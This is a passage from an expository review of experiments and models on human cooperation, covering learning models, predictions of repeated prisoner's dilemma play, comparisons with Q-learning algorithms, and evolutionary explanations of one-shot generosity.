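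GRIM alone does not produce the moody pattern either. The pattern disappeared when Ezaki and colleagues replaced gradual learning with a noisy GRIM strategy. A player with an aspiration level of 0.5 is satisfied with one cooperating neighbour, because she then earns 0.75. She would therefore react the same way to one cooperating neighbour as to four, whereas people's responses change gradually with the number of cooperators.

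The Madrid data also count against plain GRIM. If disappointed players gave up cooperation for good, players who had just cooperated should have become less likely to cooperate again as the game went on. But in both parts with fixed neighbours, they were about as likely to do so in the last 20 rounds as in the first 20. The only noticeable change was in the first part, where players became less likely to return to cooperation after defecting.

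### Fitting the models to people

*Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (Horita, Takezawa and colleagues, 2017) tested these ideas on 200 students at Hokkaido University. Groups of four played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and 20 of a public goods game. Half the students kept the same partners throughout each game, and the computer reshuffled the others after every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator gave up 15 of her 25 yen, and each of her three partners received 10.

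The students' behaviour differed from the earlier moody pattern. In fixed groups, they cooperated more when others had cooperated, even if they themselves had just defected. Their own last action changed how much they cooperated overall, but in the prisoner's dilemma it did not significantly change how strongly they responded to others.

Horita and colleagues compared four models using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards accurate predictions and penalises extra parameters. Lower numbers are better:

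| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, fixed | Prisoner's dilemma, reshuffled | Public goods, fixed | Public goods, reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperation | 2,423 | 2,279 | 1,316 | 757 |
| Moody conditional cooperation | 2,037 | 1,869 | 715 | −160 |
| Bush-Mosteller | 1,901 | 1,522 | 820 | −218 |
| Roth-Erev | 1,899 | 1,611 | 745 | −222 |

Reinforcement learning did better in three of the four cases, and the moody rule did better in fixed public goods groups. Directional learning fitted the public goods data worse than all four models, although Burton-Chellew, Nax and West had found support for it. Horita and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to method, since the earlier researchers tested whether directional effects were significant but did not compare how well complete models predicted choices.

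The fitted aspiration level is a problem for both theories. In both games and with both kinds of groups, it was below 10 yen, the lowest payoff anyone could receive. So in the fitted model, no outcome disappointed players, and every outcome reinforced their last action, some more than others. Ezaki and colleagues' explanation requires players to be disappointed when they are exploited, and the patterns in their simulations mostly disappeared when every payoff was satisfactory.

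Horita and colleagues report that simulations of the fitted models nonetheless reproduced the students' behaviour. This may be because reinforcement makes fixed groups increasingly differ in how much they cooperate. A player who defects once in a highly cooperative group is probably still very likely to cooperate afterwards, so she will seem to respond to her partners' cooperation.

Reinforcement models may also have fitted well because they use more of each player's history. The moody rule uses only a player's last action, while a reinforcement learner's probability of cooperating depends on all her earlier choices. Suppose again that nobody learns, and that half the players cooperate 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent. If someone cooperates four times and then defects, a model with a one-round memory gives her an 18 percent chance of cooperating next. A model that uses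 all five choices can classify her as one of the cooperators and put the chance at 90 percent. It would fit the data better even though no reinforcement had taken place.

Horita and colleagues estimated one set of parameters for all 100 people in each condition, so their comparison cannot rule this out. Separate estimates for each person would be better, but Cimini and Sánchez had found the existing network data too noisy for that and called for experiments designed for the purpose. *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* infers strategies directly from people's choices, but in two-person games.

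### More than one process can produce the same pattern

These models show that conditional behaviour can arise without a conditional rule, but people may still follow such a rule, and could even learn it. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators*, simulated players who see how many neighbours cooperate and keep a separate score for each action in each situation, taking future payoffs into account. These players often learned to cooperate when many of their neighbours did, and sometimes to defect when nearly all of them did. A population of only these players cooperated about 47 percent of the time in a mild dilemma. However, the researchers measured cooperation only after a million rounds.

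A different kind of model can also fit the same data. Gallotti and Grujić (2019), in *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation*, used decision times from Madrid to model each choice as a gradual accumulation of noisy evidence for cooperating or defecting. Players began with a slight bias towards cooperation, which faded as others defected. After each break between parts of the experiment, the bias returned to its original level. An aspiration learner who carried her probability of cooperating over unchanged from the previous part would not show this recovery.

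Some evidence does favour an explicit response to other people. In half of the Zurich sessions, players filled in their conditional tables before the ten rounds began, so learning from payoffs within the session cannot explain those answers. Many Madrid students also wrote afterwards that they had tried to encourage cooperation or reach a better result for everyone.

A player who learns only from payoffs should respond to the last round in the same way whether she stays with the same people or is reshuffled into a new group. But in Madrid, when neighbours changed every round, conditional cooperators who had just cooperated were less likely to do so again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. In the Hokkaido prisoner's dilemma, players stopped responding to others' choices when groups were reshuffled, and in the public goods game they responded less strongly. Reciprocity explains these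 differences more easily than payoff learning does, since there is little point in rewarding people who are about to leave. In the German experiment, however, players adjusted their choices in much the same way with or without reshuffling.

A more direct test would hide other people's actions. Grujić and Lenaerts hid only payoffs, so their players could follow a conditional rule in both versions of the experiment. If players saw only their own payoffs and still showed the moody pattern, that would show they can produce it without watching others.

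The experimenter would have to hide the payoff rule as well as the actions, as in a black box, because players who knew the rule could work out from their earnings how many neighbours had cooperated. In the German game, for example, a cooperator who earned 60 cents could tell that exactly two of her four neighbours had cooperated. In the black-box public goods games, groupmates' cooperation had no significant effect on players' choices, which is discouraging for aspiration learning. But the researchers designed that analysis around directional rules, so it does not test whether people repeat whatever satisfied them.

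Another experiment could show players everyone's actions and add a random bonus or deduction to each player's payoff. A conditional cooperator who knows that the bonus is random should ignore it. An aspiration learner who receives a bonus would become more likely to repeat their last action, whether they cooperated or defected.

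## Which account better predicts repeated games between two people?

In a two-person prisoner's dilemma, a player sees exactly what her partner did, whereas in groups and networks several people affect each payoff. Experimenters can also give her dozens of new partners in an hour. Economists have run enough of these games to test whether a model can predict sessions that its builders have not seen.

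### When cooperation pays and when it is safe

Most of these experiments use indefinitely repeated games, in which each round leads to another with a fixed probability δ. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared such games with games of a known length. People cooperated in about 35 percent of their choices when δ was three quarters, which gives an average of four rounds. When they knew there would be exactly four rounds, they cooperated in about 25 percent, according to his data as reported in *Predicting Human Cooperation* (Nay and Vorobeychik, 2016).

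To see when cooperation pays, take a game in which mutual cooperation earns 40 cents each, mutual defection earns 25, and a defector facing a cooperator earns 50 and leaves the cooperator 12. Suppose that δ is one half, so a supergame lasts two rounds on average, and that everyone either plays GRIM or always defects. A player can then expect these totals:

| Her strategy | Partner plays GRIM | Partner always defects |
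|---|---|---|
| **GRIM** | 80 | 37 |
| **Always defect** | 75 | 50 |

If her partner plays GRIM, she does best to play it too, so cooperation can be an equilibrium. In general, this requires δ to be at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is 10/25, or 0.4, here.

But cooperating is risky. Playing GRIM gains her only 5 cents if her partner plays it and costs her 13 if he always defects, so it is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance of meeting a GRIM player is above 13/18, or 72 percent. Economists call cooperation risk-dominant if GRIM is the better choice when that chance is one half. This requires δ to be at least 1 − (R − P)/(T − S), here 1 − 15/38, or 0.61. If δ rises to three quarters, the possible gain grows to 35 cents while the loss stays at 13, and a 27 percent chance is enough. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation can be an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.5 and is risk-dominant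 if δ is at least 0.6.

In a repeated game, unlike in a single round, a selfish player's best choice depends on what she expects her partner to do, so belief learning can change how she opens a supergame. In a population of only these two strategies, GRIM spreads under the replicator equation if more than 72 percent of players already use it and disappears if fewer do. Either process can therefore raise or lower cooperation, so the direction of change cannot show which one is at work.

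### Up to 77 supergames in an hour

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2007), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested six versions of this game on 266 students in New York. They varied δ and the reward for mutual cooperation, and each student played only one version. A session went on for an hour, with a new random partner for every supergame, so each student played between 23 and 77 supergames. The last two columns show how many students cooperated in the opening round:

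| δ | Reward (cents) | Chance of meeting GRIM that makes GRIM pay | First supergame | All supergames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | It never pays | 34% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

Beginners responded little to δ. With a reward of 40, they even cooperated less in the version where cooperation was much safer, and this pattern reversed only after they gained experience.

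If we treat everyone who cooperated in the first supergame as a GRIM player, comparing the third and fourth columns correctly predicts whether cooperation rose or fell in five of the six versions. The exception is the version with δ of one half and a reward of 48, where cooperation started well above the required 38 percent but still fell on average. Some people who cooperated at first may not have been playing GRIM. In that version, GRIM matched only 35 percent of play in the supergames that began within the first ten rounds.

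In the version where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, opening cooperation fell from 29 percent in the earliest supergames to 5.5 percent after 110 rounds of experience, about the level in one-shot games. It fell from 31 to 22 percent where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, and rose from 47 to 71 percent where it was both. Even then, cooperation was lower at the end than at the start in three of nine sessions. Only the most favourable version produced high cooperation in every session. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a later survey of many experiments, confirmed that cooperation is more likely where it can be an equilibrium.

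In all six versions, students were more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore fitted a belief-learning model in which a player estimates how common GRIM and always defect are, updates the estimate after each supergame, and usually picks the strategy with the higher expected payoff. The model has six parameters for each player: two for her initial beliefs, one for how fast old experience loses influence, and three for how random her choices are and how quickly that randomness shrinks.

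Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated these numbers separately for each student, which avoids the bias that Wilcox found in pooled data. But a few dozen choices per student are not much evidence for estimating six numbers. The average estimate of one randomness parameter exceeded 10²⁸⁰ in every version, which is too large to describe anyone's psychology. Dal Bó and Fréchette were interested in the simulated sessions rather than the estimates. Simulated cooperation rates differed from the real ones by 5 percentage points on average and never by more than 19, but the model had been fitted to the same sessions.

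They then extended the simulations to 1,000 supergames. In the most favourable version, almost everybody ended up cooperating. In the version with δ of one half and a reward of 48, simulated sessions of 14 players tended to end with either about 1 or about 11 cooperators, depending on chance.

### The strategies people use

Rossetti and Hilbe compared such experiments with the evolutionary literature and concluded that theory is better at predicting when people cooperate than which strategies they use. People cooperate more when cooperation is worth more and when the game is more likely to continue, as the models predict. But most people in indefinitely repeated games seem to use tit-for-tat, GRIM or always defect, whereas evolutionary simulations usually favour win-stay, lose-shift.

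It does better in the simulations because simulated players make mistakes and it recovers from them, whereas one accidental defection ends mutual cooperation between two tit-for-tat players. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (Dal Bó and Pujals, 2020) reports a related result, that under the replicator equation, when players are patient and make rare mistakes, unforgiving strategies like GRIM cannot attract the population from a wide range of starting points.

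The payoffs in these experiments sometimes made win-stay, lose-shift ineffective, but people also avoid it where it would work well. A player who defects once against a partner using it gains T − R now and loses R − P in the next round, when both defect. With a reward of 40, she gains 10 and then loses 15, so this loss deters her only if δ is above two thirds. With a reward of 32, it never does. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, ran games with rewards of 40 and 48 and δ of 0.9 and 0.95, where the loss should deter defection. They estimated that tit-for-tat, GRIM and their variants accounted for 83 to 95 percent of people's strategies, and none of the players used win-stay, lose-shift.

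Rossetti and Hilbe suggest that people find the strategy hard to interpret, because a player who uses it returns to cooperation only after both sides have defected. They also mention theoretical work that partly defends the evolutionary approach. When exploration is frequent, evolution favours whichever strategy would win a round-robin tournament, and tit-for-tat often does well in these. People explore a great deal, so the evolutionary prediction may be poor because the simulated populations hardly explore.

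Strategies are difficult to estimate because different ones can produce the same choices. If two players cooperate in every round, both could be playing GRIM, tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation. In the New York data, GRIM matched 27.6 percent of play and tit-for-tat matched 27.9 percent, but these were largely the same supergames. Some researchers ask people to choose a strategy from a menu, and others calculate which strategy on a list would most probably have produced a person's choices. Both methods can miss a strategy that the researchers did not list. Experimenters can get more varied histories by randomly reversing some choices, and people then appear more lenient and seem to remember more than one round.

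A simpler approach is to count how often people cooperate after each outcome. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, did so for 161 sessions from 17 papers, with 2,612 participants:

| Last round | People who cooperate next | Tit-for-tat | GRIM | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 97% | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
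| She cooperated, he defected | 31% | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| She defected, he cooperated | 33% | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| Both defected | 5% | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

The last row is incompatible with widespread use of win-stay, lose-shift. The second row fits none of the three strategies, because almost a third of exploited players cooperate again.

The table is also evidence against payoff-based learning from one round to the next. People return to cooperation far more often after exploiting someone, which earns the highest payoff, than after mutual defection. Part of this difference arises because people who always defect spend many rounds in mutual defection, but they cannot account for the third of players who give up a successful defection. These players also do not show the moody pattern, since those who have just defected clearly respond to a partner who cooperated.

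### Predicting sessions in advance

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder built their model on these regularities. Everyone in it responds to the last round in the same fixed way, cooperating with probability 99.5 percent after mutual cooperation, 35.5 percent after a mismatch and 1.2 percent after mutual defection. Players learn only whether to open a supergame with cooperation. The probability of doing so is

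1 / (1 + exp(−(−0.268 + 1.291Δ + *e*))).

Δ is the amount by which δ exceeds the threshold for risk dominance, and *e* is the player's experience, which starts at 0. After each supergame, the model multiplies her total payoff by 0.182, then adds the result to *e* if she opened with cooperation or subtracts it if she opened with defection. Payoffs are rescaled so that mutual defection earns 0 and mutual cooperation earns 1.

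Suppose that Δ is 0, δ is 0.8, exploiting a partner earns 3 and being exploited earns −2. A new player cooperates in the first round 43 percent of the time. If her first supergame consists of five rounds of mutual cooperation, the probability that she cooperates in the first round of the next one rises to 66 percent. If she instead exploits her partner once and then both defect for four rounds, it falls to 31 percent. A supergame of only mutual defection leaves it unchanged, so the payoff from mutual defection serves as a fixed aspiration level. A version of the model that estimated this level from the data predicted no better.

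The test was to predict average cooperation in a session from its payoffs, its δ, and the number and length of its supergames, without any information about how the people in it behaved. The researchers estimated the model on nine tenths of the sessions and predicted the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every session. They also tried two harder tasks. In one, the model had to predict sessions whose Δ lay in a range absent from the sessions used to estimate it. In the other, it had to predict the second halves of sessions after being fitted to the first halves of other sessions. Converted to percentage points, the typical errors (root mean square) were:

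| Method | New sessions | New range of Δ | Second halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every session | 22.7 | 29.7 | 26.4 |
| Straight line in Δ | 13.7 | 16.0 | 16.8 |
| Best machine-learning method | 12.0 | 15.3 | 15.9 |
| Learning model | 11.7 | 13.3 | 14.8 |

The learning model has only six parameters, yet it predicted at least as well as the best of several machine-learning methods in every comparison. Its advantage was negligible for new sessions similar to those used for fitting and larger for sessions that differed from them. A model that captures something of the process should show this pattern, because a purely statistical method has little basis for predicting outside the range of its data. In the model, learning accounts for about 88 percent of the differences between conditions by the last supergame, and the direct effect of Δ accounts for the rest.

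The model also explains why unusually long early supergames raise cooperation later in a session. A player who opens with defection collects most of her gain at once, while one who opens with cooperation can profit from every additional round. The model fit worse when it reinforced players by their average payoff per round instead of their total payoff.

Reinforcement did better than belief learning here, but the models differed in more than how players learn. A model in which players form beliefs about how common tit-for-tat and always defect are had a typical error of 13.8 points, and one that reinforced whole strategies had an error of 13.2. Both of these rival models assumed that players follow a pure strategy after the first round, apart from occasional slips, and that assumption may explain their larger errors. The comparison included no model of copying, and players in these experiments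 would have little to copy because they normally see only the results of their own supergames.

Chance limits any such prediction. The researchers simulated 10,000 supergames for the New York version with δ of one half and a reward of 48, again with 14 players. In the middle 90 percent of simulated sessions, cooperation ranged from 0 to 79 percent, although all the players followed the same rule. In the same version, Dal Bó and Fréchette's sessions with belief learners split into two groups. Experimenters who run two or three sessions under such conditions could easily mistake chance for a treatment effect. They could also mistake a player who had a run of bad partners for a different type of person.

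### Predicting the next choice

Nay and Vorobeychik had earlier tried to predict individual choices. They combined 168,386 decisions from 30 versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some with random errors, random payoffs or a known last round. Their model uses one logistic regression to predict a player's first move from the features of the game, and another to predict later moves from the same features, both players' last actions and the round number. They predicted the choices in each version after fitting the model to the other 29.

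The model correctly predicted 68 percent of first moves and 86 percent of later ones. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the model knew what both players had just done, and people mostly repeat their last action. Predicting that they always do would also be right 86 percent of the time in the sessions that Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tabulated. Nay and Vorobeychik themselves stress this inertia. In their simulations of an average game, players cooperated in 68 percent of later rounds if everyone cooperated in the first, and in 18 percent if nobody did.

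Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder also tested a version of experience-weighted attraction that adjusts its own parameters. It predicted 62 percent of later moves, no better than a model that used only the average level of cooperation. When they simulated whole games from the games' features alone, its typical error for average cooperation was 19 points, compared with 13 for their own model and 11 for a version that used only the first-move regression. This does not show that learning in general fails to explain cooperation, because the model learned about single moves and could not take account of δ. Their own model succeeds by having players learn about the opening of a supergame from everything that follows it.

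### Do people also learn within a supergame?

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder found that people's responses to the previous round hardly changed with experience, and allowing these responses to change in the model did not improve its predictions. They suggest that people learn mainly where learning raises their earnings most. They calculate that a player among people who learn as the model describes would earn 43.6 per session without learning, 54.3 if she learned only how to play the first round, and 55.4 if she also learned how to respond to the previous round.

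In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Romero and Rosokha (2017) found evidence that learning during a supergame matters. They had students at Purdue University write if-then rules that made their choices for them. The students could revise their rules freely between supergames, but in one treatment had to pay to revise them during a supergame. Those who could revise at any time started with uncooperative rules and gradually learned more cooperative ones. Those who had to pay did not, although they had ten minutes to prepare their first rules and could make them as complex as they liked.

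The students seem to have needed to experiment with a partner before they discovered that cooperation could work. This does not directly contradict the other model's fixed responses, because writing a rule in advance differs from choosing round by round, and the analysis covers only the 74 students who answered every quiz question correctly. It does suggest that a model can predict average cooperation well and still leave out some of the learning that produces it.

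### People and Q-learning algorithms

If reinforcement alone were enough to produce human cooperation, algorithms that start with no knowledge of the game should come to behave like people. Kasberger and colleagues tested this with Q-learning, a standard method in computer science. A Q-learning algorithm estimates the long-run value of each action after each possible outcome of the last round. After every choice, it moves the estimate for that choice part of the way towards the payoff it received plus δ times the highest estimated value in the next round. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate but sometimes picks one at random, which it does less often over time.

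The researchers trained 1,000 pairs of algorithms in each of twelve conditions, normally until neither had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds. They compared the results with earlier experiments on people and with 240 new participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. Each cell gives the percentage of cooperation among people, then among algorithms:

| δ | Reward 32 | Reward 40 | Reward 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
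| 0.5 | 8 / 0 | 21 / 0 | 45 / 3 |
| 0.75 | 19 / 0 | 60 / 0.4 | 68 / 31 |
| 0.9 | 36 / 9 | 80 / 39 | 89 / 66 |
| 0.95 | 52 / 38 | 83 / 55 | 88 / 60 |

People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve conditions, and the difference was significant in eight. The gap was widest, at 59 points, when δ was 0.75 and the reward was 40, where cooperation is risk-dominant but still costly if the partner defects. Algorithms that explored much more overtook people when δ was 0.95 and the reward was 40 or 48, but only by 2 to 4 points. In some less favourable conditions, extra exploration made the algorithms cooperate even less.

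The algorithms also cooperated differently from people. Many learned win-stay, lose-shift, and many others learned to cooperate only after mutual defection, so that both partners alternated between cooperating and defecting together. They hardly ever learned GRIM. But each algorithm kept the same partner throughout its training, whereas people change partners after every supergame. When the researchers reshuffled groups of ten algorithms in the same way, GRIM became the main cooperative strategy. Cooperation stayed below 10 percent except in the two most favourable conditions, so the gap between people and algorithms was wider in this fairer comparison.

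Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He found correlations above 0.8 between the cooperation of people and of Q-learners across games. He could also use the replicator equation, applied to GRIM and always defect, to predict where both begin to cooperate. But a high correlation only requires that people and algorithms cooperate more in the same games. The twelve pairs of numbers in the table have a correlation of 0.87, despite large gaps within the pairs. Reinforcement therefore accounts well for how incentives change cooperation, but badly for how much people cooperate and which strategies they use.

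The human learning model avoids these failures because its players do not have to discover reciprocity. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder used human data to estimate how people respond to the previous round, and gave every simulated player those responses from the start. Since people's responses barely change during a session, they must have acquired most of them before it began.

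## Can evolution explain the cooperation people bring to the first round?

Learning during a session cannot explain a player's first choice, because she has no results to learn from yet. Learning models therefore start from random values or from human data. They leave a large amount of initial cooperation unexplained. Contributions to public goods games start at about half the endowment, and 70 percent of the German students cooperated in their first round on the grid. People also cooperate in one-shot games with strangers.

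However, a participant has been learning for about twenty years before the experiment. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* raises the possibility that people cooperate in one-shot games because most of their everyday interactions are repeated. If helping classmates and colleagues usually benefits a participant in the end, ordinary payoff-based learning could give her a cooperative habit that she brings to the first round.

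Anyone who infers evolved altruism from laboratory giving has to show that people mean to help, that they inherited the tendency, and that their ancestors did not later recover what they gave up by helping.

### Giving by mistake

Mistakes in an ordinary public goods game look like generosity. If half the players understand the game and give nothing, and the other half choose at random, the average contribution is 25 percent of the endowment, even if no one is altruistic.

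Cognition and Culture's *A deflationary approach to economic games* reports that Rolf Kümmerli, Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues tested this objection with games in which players earn more by contributing. People gave more than usual but still held some back and saw their groupmates as competitors. Neither selfishness nor kindness predicts this. The researchers concluded that people tend to avoid contributing nothing or everything. Error could also explain why black-box players initially contributed about as much as players in ordinary games.

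The best reply comes from games that are harder to misunderstand. Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, describe a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's choice before making his own. If she has cooperated, he can choose 5 for each of them, or 7 for himself and nothing for her. In similar games with more than two levels of cooperation, 40 to 60 percent of second movers gave more when the first mover had given more. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. People very often reject offers below 20 percent of the sum, and it is hard to see what they could have misunderstood.

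Error can explain part of the average first-round contribution, perhaps a large part, but it can't explain every case in which people help or harm strangers at their own expense. In the earlier experiments, people gave somewhat less to computers than to humans, which also supports the view that error explains some of their giving but not all of it.

### Strong reciprocity and competing groups

Fehr and Henrich call people strong reciprocators if they will give up resources to reward kindness and punish norm violations, even when they can gain nothing from it later. They see this behavior as an adaptation rather than a mistake. It needs a special explanation because strong reciprocators earn less than selfish members of the same group.

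Group selection is one such explanation. Suppose that everyone starts with 10 units, and each cooperator pays 1 to produce 3, which her large group shares equally. There are two groups of the same size:

| | Cooperators have | Defectors have |
|---|---|---|
| Group with 80% cooperators | 11.4 | 12.4 |
| Group with 20% cooperators | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| Average over both groups | 11.04 | 10.96 |

Defectors do better within each group, but cooperators do slightly better overall because most of them live in the more productive group. If the groups had 70 and 30 percent cooperators instead, cooperators would average 10.74 and defectors 11.26, and cooperation would decline. So group selection requires large differences between groups, which migration tends to remove.

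Culture might preserve the differences. In *The Role of Culture in Evolutionary Theories of Human Cooperation*, Qirko (2021) reports that supporters of this idea think groups with more cooperative norms outcompeted others, and that genes for learning and internalising such norms then spread too. Henrich and Henrich (2006), in *Culture, evolution and the puzzle of human cooperation*, set out a mathematical framework for how genes and culture evolve together. Critics are not convinced that the experiments require this explanation. Price (2008) found the data on strong reciprocity useful but saw no convincing case that human cooperation required group selection.

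### Old dispositions in a new setting

The simplest alternative is that people evolved to cooperate in small groups where they met repeatedly, and apply the same dispositions to anonymous strangers in a laboratory. Biologists call this a mismatch. In *The Biological and Evolutionary Logic of Human Cooperation*, Burnham and Johnson (2005) argued that one-shot cooperation is maladaptive and evolved through individual selection. Hagen and Hammerstein, in *Game theory and human evolution*, also criticised the cultural group selection explanation, and concluded that the experiments expose the limits of how economists and biologists implicitly model the mind.

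Fehr and Henrich object that such a blunt disposition should make people behave much the same whether or not they will meet again, but their behavior differs. When players could punish each other, they contributed 95 percent of their endowment in repeated games but 60 to 70 percent in one-shot games. In another experiment, 82 percent of responders in the ultimatum game demanded more once future proposers could see their record, which made a reputation for toughness worth having.

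Fehr and Henrich also point out that other primates live in small groups with repeated encounters but have not developed anything like strong reciprocity. This argument is weaker, because an animal that never evolved much reciprocity has no tendency to reciprocate that it could misapply.

The two sides also disagree about the past. Fehr and Henrich describe hunter-gatherers who often met strangers, sometimes with fatal results. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, husbands and wives were born 70 kilometres apart on average, which implies that a person looking for a partner covered an area with about 1,500 inhabitants, too many to have a lasting relationship with each of them. But this figure only shows how many people someone might have met, not how many of their chances to cooperate were with people they would never see again.

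### Never knowing that an encounter is unique

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, made the mismatch idea more precise. People can't be certain that they will never meet someone again. Mistaking a stranger for a future partner wastes one favour, but mistaking a future partner for a stranger may lose them a long and beneficial relationship. Selection should therefore favour people who often make the smaller mistake to avoid the larger one.

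In the simulations, pairs of agents played either a single round of a prisoner's dilemma or a series that continued after each round with probability δ. Each agent saw a cue about which type of game it was playing, in the form of a number drawn from one of two overlapping bell curves, and then chose between tit-for-tat and always defecting. In each population of 500, agents reproduced in proportion to their payoffs for 10,000 generations.

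The logic fits in one line. Let cooperation cost *c* and bring the partner *b*. Suppose an agent has concluded that the encounter is unique. Let *q* be the chance that this conclusion is wrong, and *r* the chance that the partner cooperates if it is wrong. Cooperating costs *c* in any case, and brings later rounds of mutual cooperation only if the game continues and the partner cooperates too. It therefore pays if

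*qr*(*b* − *c*) × δ/(1 − δ) > *c*,

where δ/(1 − δ) is the expected number of later rounds. The next table uses *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and equal numbers of unique and repeated encounters. It assumes that partners at first cooperate only when they expect to meet again:

| Chance that the agent is wrong | Average length of repeated games | Expected later gain | Evolved chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
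| 16% | 5 rounds | 1.07 | 87% |
| 16% | 10 rounds | 2.40 | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 1.12 | 47% |

The gain exceeds the cost in every row, and agents that at first almost never cooperated in these situations evolved to cooperate often. In *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, Krasnow and Delton (2016) stress that group selection was impossible in these simulations.

This answers Fehr and Henrich's main objection, because the agents do distinguish between kinds of encounter. They cooperate more when the cues suggest a lasting relationship, but still cooperate sometimes when the cues suggest otherwise. It also answers Fehr and Henrich's argument that selection should favour defection whenever the chance of meeting again is low. In the game they consider, each round is followed by another with a known probability. If that probability is 8 percent, a player can expect fewer than 0.1 further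 rounds, whereas an 8 percent chance of a relationship that averages ten rounds gives an expected 0.7 further rounds.

The explanation fits laboratory experiments less well. In a second version of the model, agents inherited a threshold for how much evidence they needed before treating an encounter as unique. They evolved to cooperate in about 60 percent of the unique encounters and to defect in only 1 percent of the repeated ones. With equal numbers of each, the agents cooperated unless the cues put the chance of meeting again below about 8 percent. An experimenter's promise of anonymity should lower most people's estimate of that chance below this threshold, and 96 percent of the 120 participants whom Fehr and Henrich questioned said they had believed the instructions.

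Delton and colleagues reply that what people report may differ from the estimates that govern their behaviour. They cite experiments in which stronger guarantees of anonymity made people less generous and pictures of eyes made them more generous. However, a 2017 meta-analysis by Stefanie Northover and colleagues found that pictures of eyes had no overall effect on generosity. Fehr and Henrich object that appeals to unconscious mechanisms are hard to refute, which is fair unless someone specifies what would change the unconscious estimate.

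The two sides disagree about how often our ancestors met strangers only once, and this matters more for some versions of the model than others. Delton and colleagues think that even 10 percent of unique encounters is probably ten times too high for our ancestors. In their simulations, the percentage of unique encounters explained about 2 percent of the variation in results when the willingness to cooperate evolved, but 32 percent when the evidence threshold evolved. Modern records of social contact in *We'll Meet Again* suggest that truly unique encounters are rare, although these records are weak evidence about life in the Kalahari.

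A more basic weakness is that an agent that begins by defecting can never switch to cooperation. Suppose it could switch as soon as a second round revealed the mistake. A tit-for-tat partner would defect once in response and then cooperate again. In the ten-round example, the loss from wrongly defecting would shrink from 18 to 2.7, and the expected gain from cooperating immediately would fall from 2.40 to 0.36, well below the cost. One-shot generosity therefore evolves this easily only if the damage from an initial defection is very hard to repair. Luke McNally and Colby Tanner raised the issue of flexible and forgiving strategies in a 2011 comment on the model.

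### Repetition and group competition together

Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) question in *Super-additive cooperation* whether repeated encounters produce cooperation at all once strategies become more flexible. In their simulations, players took turns sending each other any part of an endowment, and each transfer doubled in value. A strategy consisted of an opening transfer and a response to the partner's last transfer.

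Cooperation survived when players could only follow strategies of always returning more than they received, always less, or always the same. It collapsed when they could also use what the researchers call ambiguous reciprocity, which means giving more than a stingy partner and less than a generous one. For example, a player who returns 0.3 plus 0.4 times what she received gives 0.3 to a partner who gave nothing and 0.7 to a partner who gave the maximum of 1. Two such players end up each giving half. These strategies invaded cooperative populations and were then replaced by strategies that always returned less than they received. Increasing the number of encounters from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

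Competition between groups, without repeated encounters, also failed to produce cooperation under most conditions. It worked only if few people migrated, the richer group nearly always won, and migrants moved before producing anything, so they carried no gains to their new group.

Combining repeated encounters with group competition often produced much more cooperation than the sum of their separate effects. Repeated encounters made cooperative strategies profitable, and group competition prevented ambiguous reciprocity from undermining them. Only 4 to 7 percent of the variation in strategies was between groups, compared with 36 percent in the earlier example with 80 and 20 percent cooperators. The combination therefore needs far smaller differences between groups.

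Efferson and colleagues then ran a one-shot version of the game with Ngenika and Perepka people in Papua New Guinea. First movers sent more to members of their own group, and second movers tended to return more than they received within the group and less outside it. Among the simulated histories, only the combination reliably predicted this pattern.

The simulations are a serious challenge to Delton and colleagues' model, in which agents could choose only between tit-for-tat and constant defection. The experiment is weaker evidence about our evolutionary past, because people in two neighbouring groups could have learned from their parents, or from their own dealings, to treat insiders generously and outsiders cautiously.

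### How much societies differ

If everyone inherited the same fixed level of generosity, people everywhere should start at similar levels. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran economic games in fifteen small-scale societies and published the full results in 2005. Average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from about a quarter of the money to more than half. People offered more in societies that traded more in markets and where people gained more from cooperating in everyday work. Within a society, individual characteristics such as wealth did not consistently predict what people did.

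The Orma, herders in Kenya, recognised the public goods game as a version of *harambee*, their custom of collecting money for projects such as schools, and contributed generously. Their first choices seem to have come from a familiar institution rather than a general attitude to strangers.

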